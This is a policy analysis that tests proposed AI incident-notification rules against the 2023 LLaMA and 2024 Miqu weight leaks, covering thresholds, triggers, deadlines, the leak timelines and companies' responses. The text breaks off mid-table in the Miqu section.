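# The LLaMA and Miqu weight leaks as tests of notification rules

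## What a notification rule for leaked weights must specify

In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had meant for approved researchers, spread across the internet. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model that became known as Miqu. In a study of how AI companies could protect their models, the American research organization RAND (2024) counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on these two leaks.

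A notification rule is a duty or agreed practice of telling a named recipient about a defined event within a set time. No such rule bound Meta or Mistral when their models leaked. Legislators and researchers have since written rules that would require developers to report certain AI incidents to an authority, or governments to report them to other governments. The course of both leaks is partly known, so they can be used to test whether a rule would have required a report, when, and to whom.

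### Why nobody can recall a copied file

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it without spending what the developer spent on computing, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the file, the holder needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of that computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and a skilled holder might infer the architecture from the weights.

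A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can log what users do, refuse requests and close accounts. It loses these controls once others have the file. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists what developers can no longer do after deliberately publishing a model: monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse and trace misuse to its source. Holders can also train the safeguards away, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of published text models that people have modified for that purpose. Both works are about deliberate publication, but a leak causes the same losses because others hold the file in either case.

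Deleting leaked weights from the web helps only somewhat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users. Anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep it or post it again, so reporting a leak will almost never get the weights back. It might allow some time to ask hosts for removal while copies are few, find out which copy leaked, and judge what someone with bad intentions could do with the model.

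### Leak, theft and open-weight release

A leak occurs when someone publishes weights or passes them on without the developer's permission, even if the developer had allowed that person to hold them. In a theft, an intruder exfiltrates the weights, which means copying them out of a system without authorization. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download. A notification rule can treat these three cases quite differently, even though the same file may end up on the same website in each.

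A rule about "unauthorized access" to weights plainly covers an intruder who steals them. It much less clearly covers a researcher who downloads them with the developer's permission and then posts them on a forum, because only the sharing was unauthorized. This second kind of leak can also be harder for the developer to detect. An intruder has to pass through systems that the developer controls and could be monitoring. RAND notes that the largest models run to terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to spot or block. Smaller models have less of this protection. A licensed copy sits on someone else's machine, so the developer may well learn of the leak at the same time as everyone else.

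Security planning does not yet adequately address either route. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), existing incident-response frameworks largely do not cover model theft, and there is no clear way to detect it or identify who did it. An open-weight release does not raise these problems, because the developer chose to publish the weights. After such a release, as RAND observes, securing particular copies has no value, and a notice that one had leaked would give the recipient no information.

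### The five parts of a rule

A workable rule must specify five things. A scope threshold determines whether the rule covers a model or developer, usually by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A trigger is the event or finding that makes a notification due. A deadline is the time allowed for giving notice, counted from a starting event such as discovery or the end of an assessment. The recipient is the authority, state or body that must be notified.

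An invented case shows how much depends on each. Suppose a company called Tern has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and licensed a copy to a university laboratory. The law in Tern's country requires the developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to notify the national AI office within 72 hours of discovering that someone has published the weights without permission. On Monday at 9 a.m., a student at the laboratory posts the weights online. On Thursday at noon, a stranger emails Tern a link. On the following Tuesday at noon, Tern's engineers finish comparing the posted file with their own and confirm that it is genuine.

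Tern's model is in scope, and the student's act meets the trigger. If the legislature had set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, Tern would not have to report to anyone, whatever happened next. If it had written "unauthorized access", Tern's lawyers could argue that the trigger was not met. If it had chosen a harm-dependent trigger, Tern would have no duty to report until injury, death or damage had occurred, and nobody at Tern might be able to connect that harm with the file.

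The deadline looks like the firmest part of the rule, and it isn't. "Discovering" could mean the email or the confirmation, and some rules might count from the event itself:

| Starting event | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the file | Monday, 9 a.m. | Thursday, 9 a.m., three hours before Tern hears of it |
| First tip | Thursday, noon | Sunday, noon |
| Confirmation | Tuesday, noon | Friday, noon, eleven days after publication |

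The same 72-hour deadline can thus be impossible, tight or easy to meet. Existing rules leave this kind of gap. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection without formally defining them. A leak's end date is hard to define because the copies persist. Deadlines are also hard to compare across countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 27 provisions in force on reporting serious incidents and found that the reporting periods, where given, were not comparable. Some provisions borrow the period from an older regime. India, for instance, added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that trigger an existing six-hour cybersecurity duty.

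*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a rule that addresses all five parts. Providers of "frontier" systems, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models, would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident. The rule has an unusual trigger. Before deployment, the provider writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat, and any event that weakens a claim in it is an incident. Whether a leak counts would therefore depend on what the provider had argued. A leak would immediately undermine a case based on filters and monitoring on the provider's own servers, but it might not affect one based on the model being too weak to help an attacker. Coverage would also change over time, because a model that was at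 the frontier one year can fall outside the rule the next without any change to the model.

The rule must name a recipient that can monitor and investigate reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats this capacity as one of the main obstacles to a reporting system, alongside defining the reportable events. It cites an estimate that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents.

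### Sharing, reporting and responding

A notification rule covers only some of the communication that follows an incident. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. It flows in several directions, depends on trust and needs no event to trigger it. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets defined criteria, and it normally runs one way, from industry to government. Incident response is the work of containing the event and recovering from it. Tern shares information when it warns a rival about forum users who are looking for licensed copies, reports when it writes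 to the AI office, and responds when it cuts off the laboratory and sends removal requests.

The Forum warns against treating any one of these as a substitute for another. A mandate to report does not create the capacity to respond, and a deadline that implicitly requires a finished root-cause analysis will produce reports that are unreliable or unreasonably hard to write. The usual solution to the second problem is to require little at first. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's template requires only a likely cause at the outset and leaves the definitive one to a final report.

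The Forum's more contentious view is that near-misses and "precursor events" generally belong in voluntary channels, because broad mandatory triggers would bury the serious signals. A leak that has not yet hurt anyone could easily pass for a precursor event. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) instead puts weight exfiltration on a short list of events that should be reported to other governments at once, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Their reason is that the developer may observe the weights leaving, but any harm would occur outside its systems, so a trigger that requires harm delays the report until the developer learns of something it is badly placed to detect. California's SB 53, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, has such a trigger, counting exfiltration of weights only if death or bodily injury results.

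Gomez and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, at least for a trigger confined to escaped weights. The worry about floods of reports is weak here because RAND could name only one or two public examples of such an event. But they justify reporting before harm on three conditions: the time for intervening is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. A leak of a weak model fails the second condition, so a trigger that does not wait for harm needs a scope threshold to exclude such models, and the trigger and threshold have to be judged together.

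### From company to government, and from government to government

The Forum's one-way notice goes from a company to its own authorities. A state's notice to other states involves different parties and usually a different legal basis, and it is so far much less developed. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes the channel in one sentence and doesn't specify what would go through it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify or what notice each side would give the other. On November 11, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes) reported that US Treasury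 Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries planned to establish. The published terms settle only one of the five parts, the recipient.

Even a complete agreement between states would usually depend on a domestic rule requiring companies to report leaks, because private companies hold the weights and a government can pass on only what it knows. A government may learn of a leak from its intelligence services or the press, but other governments can read the press too. An official notice adds most while a leak is still little known, which is also when the government most needs the company to have reported it. The delays also add up. Suppose that Tern's country had promised to notify its neighbours within 48 hours of learning of a leak, and that Tern, alerted by the stranger's email, reported at its own deadline, noon on Sunday. The neighbours could then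 wait until noon on Tuesday, eight days after the student posted the file, even if everyone followed the rules.

### Testing a rule against a past leak

Gomez and colleagues provide a precedent for the method. They applied their own escalation criteria to ten AI incidents and asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation in each case, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the facts to see what would have changed the answer. None of the ten incidents was a leak of model weights, but the same procedure can be used for one. The first step is to set out the public record of the leak, with dates. The next is to apply the rule's wording to that record, part by part, to determine whether the model would have been in scope, whether the event would have met the trigger, when the clock would have started and run out, and who would have received the notice.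 Where the record does not show a fact, such as the hour at which a company first knew, the result should be a range or a blank. None of these rules was in force for Meta or Mistral at the time, so every result is hypothetical, and a finding that a report "would have been due" does not mean that either company missed one.

Two cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Both leaks became public, so they can reveal little about thefts that stay secret. Neither model was dangerous by present standards, and developers now openly release far stronger ones. The *International AI Safety Report* records that DeepSeek's R1, published with open weights in January 2025, performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, and that the gap between leading open-weight and closed models has narrowed since.

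That last limit makes a negative result ambiguous. If a rule would not have required a report about LLaMA, its drafters may have overlooked leaks by licensed holders, or they may have sensibly decided that a model of that strength was not worth an official's time. A compute threshold designed for later models will often exclude a 2023 model on purpose. When a model falls outside a rule's scope, it is therefore worth also checking whether the rule's trigger would have covered the leak if the model had been large enough.

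## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

### A release by application

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights). They were small for what they could do. Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the 13-billion version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks, and that the 65-billion version was competitive with Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion. Smaller models download faster and run on cheaper hardware, which made LLaMA both useful to researchers and easy to spread.

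Meta published the paper and the code for running the models, but anyone who wanted the weights had to apply through an online form. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta promised to consider applications case by case from academic researchers, industry laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society, and licensed the models for noncommercial research. Successful applicants received a personal download link. After they downloaded the files, only the license restricted them from sharing the weights.

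### Thursday or Friday

The weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message forum, about a week later, though sources disagree about the day. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the most exact time, reporting that a user called "llamanon" posted them in a chatbot thread on the technology board at around 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday, March 2 (16:15 UTC, or 10:15 a.m. US Central time). The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the post to Friday, March 3.

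The weights were probably public from Thursday, March 2, since the magazine traced the post to a particular thread and user. Only one source gives the hour, though, and it could be wrong. It seems safe to say that the weights were public by the end of Friday, March 3. The American outlets may have dated the leak from the day it became widely known. Time zones do not explain the difference, because at 16:15 UTC it was still Thursday across Europe and the United States.

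On that Friday, March 3, someone also submitted a pull request, or proposed change, to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, where Meta hosted the code. It proposed adding the leaked download, under a title about saving bandwidth. Analytics India Magazine thought it was mocking Meta's application process, and it probably was. But pull requests go to a project's maintainers, so from that day news of the leak was where Meta's staff would ordinarily see it. It is not known whether any of them read it that day.

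The leaker had shared the files as a torrent. Everyone who downloads a torrent also passes pieces of it on to others, so no central server holds the only copy. Once a few people have the complete set, the download works even if the original poster disappears. A developer can ask a website to remove its link to a torrent, but no single person or company can shut down the torrent itself.

### The leaker's own link

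Most of the public detail about the following two days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn and published the transcript of a March 6 interview with The Verge. Presser had started downloading the torrent, found that it would take more than 16 hours, and began looking through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it in the torrent by accident. The link still worked, and it downloaded the models directly from Meta at up to 220 megabytes per second.

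Late on Saturday, March 4, Presser published a short script that used the link and announced it on Twitter. By Presser's account, Meta shut off the link within two hours, at around 2 a.m. Central time. Presser's *llama-dl* (2023), the page that accompanied the script, reports the closure in an update timed at 2:43 a.m. That update has no date, but another from later the same morning is dated March 5.

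Presser had the files by then and decided to host them independently. The usual obstacle is cost, because most storage providers charge for every gigabyte downloaded, which can add up to thousands of dollars for a popular model. Cloudflare had a service without that charge. Presser copied everything there in about 90 minutes, and a further update announced the new source at 3:58 a.m. Meta had closed the fastest public route to LLaMA for roughly two hours, and it did not control the replacement.

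| US Central time | Event | Hours after the 4chan post, if it went up on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, March 2, 10:15 a.m. | "llamanon" posts the torrent | 0 |
| Friday, March 3 | A pull request on Meta's GitHub page links to it | 14 to 38 |
| Saturday, March 4, late evening | Presser publicizes the leaker's link | about 60 |
| Sunday, March 5, 2:00 to 2:43 a.m. | The link stops working | about 64 |
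| Sunday, March 5, 3:58 a.m. | Presser's mirror is complete | about 66 |

If the post went up on Friday instead, the link survived for between 26 and 50 hours.

The closure is the first public sign that Meta knew of the leak, but it doesn't establish when Meta found out. Someone at the company could have seen the 4chan thread on Thursday or the pull request on Friday and taken until Sunday to identify the right link. A surge of downloads might have alerted an engineer that same night. An automatic limit might also have cut off the link before anyone understood what had happened, since Presser could see only that it had stopped working. The timing suggests that the publicity mattered, because the link had been available for at least a day to anyone who opened the right file and failed within hours of Presser's announcement.

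The same episode shows how soon someone could have confirmed that the leak was genuine. A torrent contains a checksum (a short code that changes if the data change) for each piece of its files. Presser downloaded the files through Meta's link and pointed a torrent program at them. The program began sharing them at once, which meant they were identical to the leaked ones. Meta held the originals and could have run a similar comparison as soon as it had the torrent. It was also well placed to find the leaker. Presser thought Meta only had to search its list of issued links for the one in the torrent, but it is not publicly known whether Meta did so.

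### How fast the files moved

The full set came to 235,164,838,073 bytes, or about 235 gigabytes, as one would expect from all four models. Their exact parameter counts add up to 117.4 billion, which would take up 234.8 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Analytics India Magazine mentions only the 7-billion and 65-billion versions in the original post, but the files that Presser matched against the torrent included all four.

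How long a download took depended heavily on the route:

| Route | Average speed | Time for the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Torrent, as it first appeared to Presser | about 4 MB/s (implied) | more than 16 hours |
| Torrent, Presser's estimate of March 4 | about 11 MB/s | about 6 hours |
| The leaker's link to Meta's servers | about 200 MB/s | 19 minutes |
| Presser's mirror | about 40 MB/s | 98 minutes |

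All of these figures come from Presser, who timed the last two on a well-connected server, so a home user would have waited longer. Even the slowest route delivered the complete set within a day. The smallest model alone, roughly 13 gigabytes, would have taken about an hour over the slow torrent.

The number of people who obtained a copy is much less certain, because a torrent has no central register of downloads and nobody had any reason to report downloading the models. By March 6 Presser's announcement had more than 140,000 views. Presser assumed that thousands had downloaded the models, but this was a guess by someone who was pleased with the result.

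### From files to working models

Using the 235-gigabyte download also required suitable hardware. The largest LLaMA model needs about 130 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, more than any single graphics processor then offered. Presser estimated that running it normally took a server with eight graphics processors. Stella Biderman, director of the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that these hardware requirements would be the "number one constraint" on the model's use.

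The constraint loosened within days. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who had finished the torrent by March 4 and was running the 7-billion-parameter model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. On the morning of March 5, Presser relayed a report that someone was running the 65-billion-parameter model on one 80-gigabyte processor, rented for $1.50 an hour. That user had quantized the model, storing each parameter at lower precision, in one byte instead of two. If the Thursday date for the leak is right, this was almost exactly 72 hours after the post. By Monday, Analytics India Magazine was reporting that LLaMA ran on a mid-range gaming card and that the 7-billion-parameter version produced several words a second on an ordinary desktop processor.

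On March 10 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA models on computers without a powerful graphics card. It contains no weights, so it is not a derivative model, but it let more people use a copy of LLaMA. The next day the developer Simon Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, compared the situation to the spread of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that its makers had released openly. An update to the post describes a user who ran the 7-billion-parameter model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, with 4 gigabytes of memory. It took about ten seconds per token, which is too slow for conversation.

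Stanford researchers made the first well-known derivative, Alpaca, by training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions. Willison dates it to March 13 and puts its cost at under $600. Vicuna, a chatbot that academic researchers built on LLaMA, followed at the end of the month.

Not all of this can be credited to the leak, because Meta was also distributing copies lawfully, and a licensed user could have written llama.cpp or trained Alpaca. *Runaway LLaMA*, an account of the leak from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions that Stanford's team withheld Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. The leak let many more people try such software at home without asking anyone. That probably explains part of the speed, though there is no way to tell how much.

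Opinion about the model's quality also shifted within days. Early users found its output poor, and Presser was initially unimpressed because the 33-billion-parameter version did not seem to recognize a Star Trek captain. Presser then traced the problem to Meta's default settings for choosing each next word, which allowed too much randomness and did nothing to discourage repetition. After changing the settings, Presser judged the largest model close to GPT-3. Anyone assessing the leak's severity on its first weekend, at Meta or in a government, could easily have underrated the model by testing it with the default settings.

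### Takedowns and statements

People also began posting the weights on ordinary websites. By March 4 there were copies on Hugging Face, and another pull request on Meta's GitHub page proposed linking to them. On March 6 Meta asked for the copies to be removed, and Hugging Face complied. Vice instead describes the removal notice as a message from GitHub staff about a user's GitHub repository, and says Hugging Face's chief executive reposted the message with a warning not to upload the weights. In either case, the notice called the upload an "unauthorized distribution" of Meta's property, which a company is unlikely to write about files it believes to be fake.

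Meta was vaguer with the press. Its statement said that LLaMA was not accessible to everyone and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Read literally, this admits an attempt but leaves open whether it succeeded. Vice reported on March 7 that Meta did not deny the leak. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the files' authenticity and origin. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer with access to both versions, told The Verge that the leaked model matched the official one. Meta also defended its release method as a balance between "responsibility and openness", and Fortune (2023) reported on March 8 that the company would continue its open research practice.

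Presser's script stayed on GitHub for another two weeks. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which a contractor sent on its behalf, is dated March 20, about 15 days after Meta closed the link that the script originally used. GitHub acted on it the next day. By then, other users had made many copies of Presser's repository, and the notice alleged that most of these infringed too. Because the original and its copies numbered more than 100, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories.

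The repositories held a page of text and a script for fetching the weights from elsewhere, but never the weights themselves, so that number is not a count of leaked copies. Many of the 403 owners may never have run the script, and anyone who used the torrent directly would not appear among them. Removing the repositories did not affect the torrent or the copies on people's disks.

Meta sent these notices to hosting companies under copyright law, which gave it a way to get material removed. Informing a government would have been a separate step.

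### Whether the leak did harm

People began to argue about harm before most of them could have run the model. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", The Verge reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a passage quoted by CyberScoop that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each additional model in circulation raised the chance that someone would discover a dangerous ability in one that nobody could withdraw. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution argued that Meta had ended up with the worst combination, because malicious users would take the leaked copy while the law-abiding public still lacked access.

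The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but that there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count students who cheated with ChatGPT or websites full of machine-written filler, because nobody intended harm in those cases. Presser drew a comparison with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which people had called dangerous in 2019 and hardly anyone thought about four years later. Presser conceded that free access to such models might become dangerous within the next ten years.

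The examples of misuse that surfaced in the first weeks were minor. A software engineer, Alfredo Ortega, connected the 13-billion-parameter model to the chat service Discord, where users got it to produce racist abuse. When Vice asked the bot who had won the Second World War, it answered with an eight-digit number. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, the best-known early abuse of LLaMA would have happened without the leak.

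Nobody documented serious harm from the leaked copies at the time, but such harm would have been difficult to document. Kapoor and Narayanan were writing within days of the leak, which is very early to look for victims. More importantly, Meta could not monitor the copies, and nobody can tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it, so the public record might look much the same even if LLaMA had helped a thousand swindlers. A notification rule triggered by harm would treat undetected harm the same as no harm.

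Biderman said that even if nobody misused the model, leaks of this kind damage trust between companies and the researchers they share with, and could make companies less willing to release anything. That fear was reasonable, but Meta became more willing to release its models.

### The senators' letter

On June 6, 2023, 95 days after the March 3 leak, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked him nine questions and requested answers by June 15.

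Their main charge was that Meta should have foreseen the model's wide distribution because the release had so little protection. They said Meta appeared not to have made any meaningful assessment of the risk. They also complained that the model had few safeguards. ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender poses as someone's son in need of money, but LLaMA complied. As evidence of actual misuse, they cited automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and the public demonstration of Alpaca, which Stanford had taken down soon after launch. In the letter, they also acknowledged that open access helps outsiders find and fix flaws and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology.

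Several of the senators' questions are relevant to drafting a notification rule. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had put in place against onward sharing, and what it had since done to track the model's distribution and use. They also asked whether Meta had changed its policies and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers instead of sending them the weights. Two other questions were about Meta's use of its customers' personal data.

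Three months after the leak, the legislators most concerned about it sent Meta nine questions, but they did not ask when the company had learned of the leak or whether it had told anyone in government. A reporting duty would have put both facts on record. It is unclear whether Meta ever answered the questions in writing. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment and, at a company meeting that week, reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

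The same article reported objections from people who work on or study open-source AI, some of them about motive. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, described the letter as intimidation that could lead to regulation of open models without any new law. These suspicions came without evidence and do not bear on whether the leak was dangerous.

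Vipul Ved Prakash, co-founder of the AI company Together and a developer of anti-spam systems, argued that spammers would ignore LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways of producing messages. This is persuasive for bulk spam, but less so for the personalized fraud that Ladish had in mind, where the main expense is writing a different message for each victim. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could misuse models like LLaMA but considered the risk acceptable because they were weaker than the largest commercial systems. He thought it often better to regulate uses of a technology than its availability, and added that LLaMA's release had made little difference to how widely such models spread. An institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had just published Falcon, a model with 40 billion parameters that Manning considered even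 better than LLaMA.

This last point seems to me the strongest in the whole dispute.

If comparable weights were going to be freely available within about three months anyway, the leak's only effect could be what people did with LLaMA in the meantime. This argument does not apply to a model far ahead of any openly available one, because a leak would give people access much earlier than they would otherwise have had it.

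Meta soon made the question largely moot. On July 18, 2023, 137 days after March 3, it released Llama 2 with Microsoft, in 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions that anyone could download under a license permitting many commercial uses. The license on the first LLaMA had not changed, but the leaked copies now offered little that their holders could not get lawfully in a better version. People soon lost sight of the distinction between leaked and released weights. In October 2023, *From Words to Watts*, a study of the energy that language models consume, described the original weights as "publicly released", although Meta had never released them to the public.

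### LLaMA's training compute

Checking LLaMA against a scope threshold requires an estimate of its training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind that research group's database of models, gives the standard formula for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs on each parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. A second pass, backwards through the model, works out how each parameter should change and takes about four more.

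For the largest LLaMA model, Meta's paper gives 65 billion parameters, and *From Words to Watts* and Vice both give 1.4 trillion training tokens. The result is

6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Epoch AI gives its highest confidence grade to estimates whose inputs the developer has reported, and considers them accurate to within a factor of three in either direction. The true figure should therefore lie between about 1.8 × 10²³ and 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A rule might conceivably add up a whole family of models, but the total for all four would be just under 10²⁴ even if each had trained on the full 1.4 trillion tokens. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 18 times the estimate for the largest model, and 10²⁶ is about 180 times.

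## The Miqu leak of January 2024

In late January 2024 an account called miqudev uploaded a language model with 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face without naming its maker. Users called it Miqu. On January 31 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, identified it as an old Mistral model that a customer's employee had leaked. Whereas Meta had given LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, Mistral had given this model to business customers, perhaps because companies with confidential data often want to run a model on their own machines. The leak therefore involved a second organization, the customer, which makes it harder to say who would have had to report it, and to which country.

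### From upload to confirmation

VentureBeat dated the upload to "on or about January 28" and reported that an anonymous 4chan user, possibly miqudev, posted a link to it the same day. The history of miqudev's Hugging Face page, *miqu-1-70b*, begins on Friday, January 26, when miqudev uploaded the smallest of the three model files. Both dates could be right, because Hugging Face allows private pages and miqudev may not have made this one public until Sunday, January 28. A 72-hour deadline running from publication would have expired on January 29 if the page became public on January 26, or on January 31 if it became public on January 28.

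miqudev wrote only a few lines about the model. One of them, in miqudev's original description, gave the prompt format (the markers that must surround a user's question) as Mistral's. The name was another hint. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked on LinkedIn whether it stood for "MIstral QUantized", and the software company Second State read it the same way. Second State also relayed a result on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, that put Miqu right behind Mistral Medium, a model that Mistral then offered only as an online service. Users noticed that the two models gave similar answers as well. Still, anyone can adopt Mistral's prompt format, and a model trained on Mistral Medium's answers would come to resemble it, so these clues could not prove a leak.

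Even users who were sure that Mistral had made the model could not tell whether it had leaked. Willison recounts that in December 2023 Mistral had released its Mixtral model by tweeting a torrent link with no explanation, then published a full description three days later. Some users took Miqu for another such stunt. Until Mensch confirmed the leak, an official following the discussion would have had little reason to call Miqu a leak rather than an open-weight release.

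Testers disagreed about how good Miqu was. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it matched or beat Mixtral in most early tests, and only GPT-4 did better on one benchmark. TechBriefly (2024) described a trial in which Miqu answered 17 of 18 multiple-choice questions correctly but ignored an instruction to acknowledge information with "OK" and did not outperform Mixtral. One commenter on Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* who had tried the model found it middling and far too ready to refuse requests.

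Mensch ended the guessing in a post dated Wednesday, January 31, in Dataconomy's reproduction. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The main training ended on September 27, 2023, the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, so the leaked model was about four months old.

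| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, January 26 | miqudev creates the page and uploads the smallest file |
| About Sunday, January 28 | Someone posts a link on 4chan |
| Tuesday, January 30 | Another user publishes a copy converted to 16-bit precision |
| Wednesday, January 31 | Mensch confirms the leak; two developers publish a further-trained version |
| Sunday, February 4 | miqudev is still accepting changes to the page |

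### What Mistral did not disclose

In his post, Mensch confirmed that the files were genuine and explained roughly how they had leaked. Mistral has not disclosed the customer's name or country, when it first learned of the leak, or whether the watermark identified the source.

Mensch mentioned the watermark only in passing. If each customer's copy had a different mark, Mistral could have identified the customer from the leaked file, and mentioning the mark would have warned the other customers. If all the copies had the same mark, it would have proved only that the model was Mistral's. Mensch also knew that the leaker was an employee and apparently had a view about the motive. Mistral probably learned these details from another source, such as the customer or the employee, because a mark could have identified only the customer. With only a few customers to ask, Mistral may not have needed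 the watermark.

The date Mistral discovered the leak matters more for a notification rule. Mistral knew by January 31, and could have known on January 26 if someone there had seen the page. For LLaMA, the closing of the leaker's download link gives a hint of when Meta reacted. There is no such hint for Miqu, because the customer's copy did not depend on Mistral's servers and Mistral had no link to close.

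It is also unclear how closely Miqu was related to Mistral's commercial product. Dataconomy said in its headline that the company had confirmed a leak of Mistral Medium, but Mensch had confirmed less than that. He called Miqu an old model and did not say whether Mistral Medium was a later version of it. He also wrote that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly", which could mean that many people at several companies had copies, or could have been an attempt to play down the leak.

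### An edit instead of a takedown

Mensch, the chief executive of the company whose model had leaked, responded on the Hugging Face page that was distributing it. VentureBeat described his response as a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". According to the page's history, it was a proposed edit to the model's description, and miqudev accepted it.

Within days of the LLaMA leak, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies. Nobody has reported a similar request from Mistral, and The Decoder wrote at the time that the company appeared to have no plans to remove the model. The miqudev account was still active on February 4, when it approved a proposal from another user, modster, to add a video to the page (*Add miku.mp4 to the readme*).

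Some users wanted the model removed even if Mistral didn't. One filed a report with Hugging Face titled *Ethical issue(s)*, linking to Mensch's confirmation and arguing that hosting the leak set a precedent that would discourage companies from contributing to the site. Most who replied opposed removal. One asked Hugging Face's staff to speak to Mistral before taking anything down, since Mistral did not seem to mind. Others promised to upload the files again or share them by torrent. Hugging Face's staff had not replied in the thread by November 2025. On February 7, BarraHome filed another complaint, also titled *Ethical issue(s)*, objecting that the converted copy was stolen from Mistral, and closed it the same day.

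Mistral had some reasons to be relaxed. The model was old, the company said it had made good progress since, and people were comparing its discarded work with GPT-4. A takedown might also have annoyed the developers whose goodwill Mistral was cultivating. But a company in this position has little reason to tell a government voluntarily, because its commercial loss may be small even when the risk to the public is significant. Only a duty to report would reliably make it do so.

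Miqudev's page was still online and popular more than a year after the leak. On April 17, 2025, Hugging Face listed it with 985 likes and 712 downloads, normally counted over the preceding month. The latest count, from May 15, 2025, is 984 likes. On May 30, 2026, a mirror of Hugging Face's website still carried the page, including instructions for loading the files into current software. A mirror is weak evidence about the original, but the files were probably still available more than two years after the leak.

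### Quantized and reconverted copies

miqudev uploaded the model in three sizes. Miqu has about 69 billion parameters, so dividing each file's size by that number gives the average storage for one parameter:

| Copy | Size | Average bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest file (q2_K) | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |
| Middle file (q4_k_m) | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
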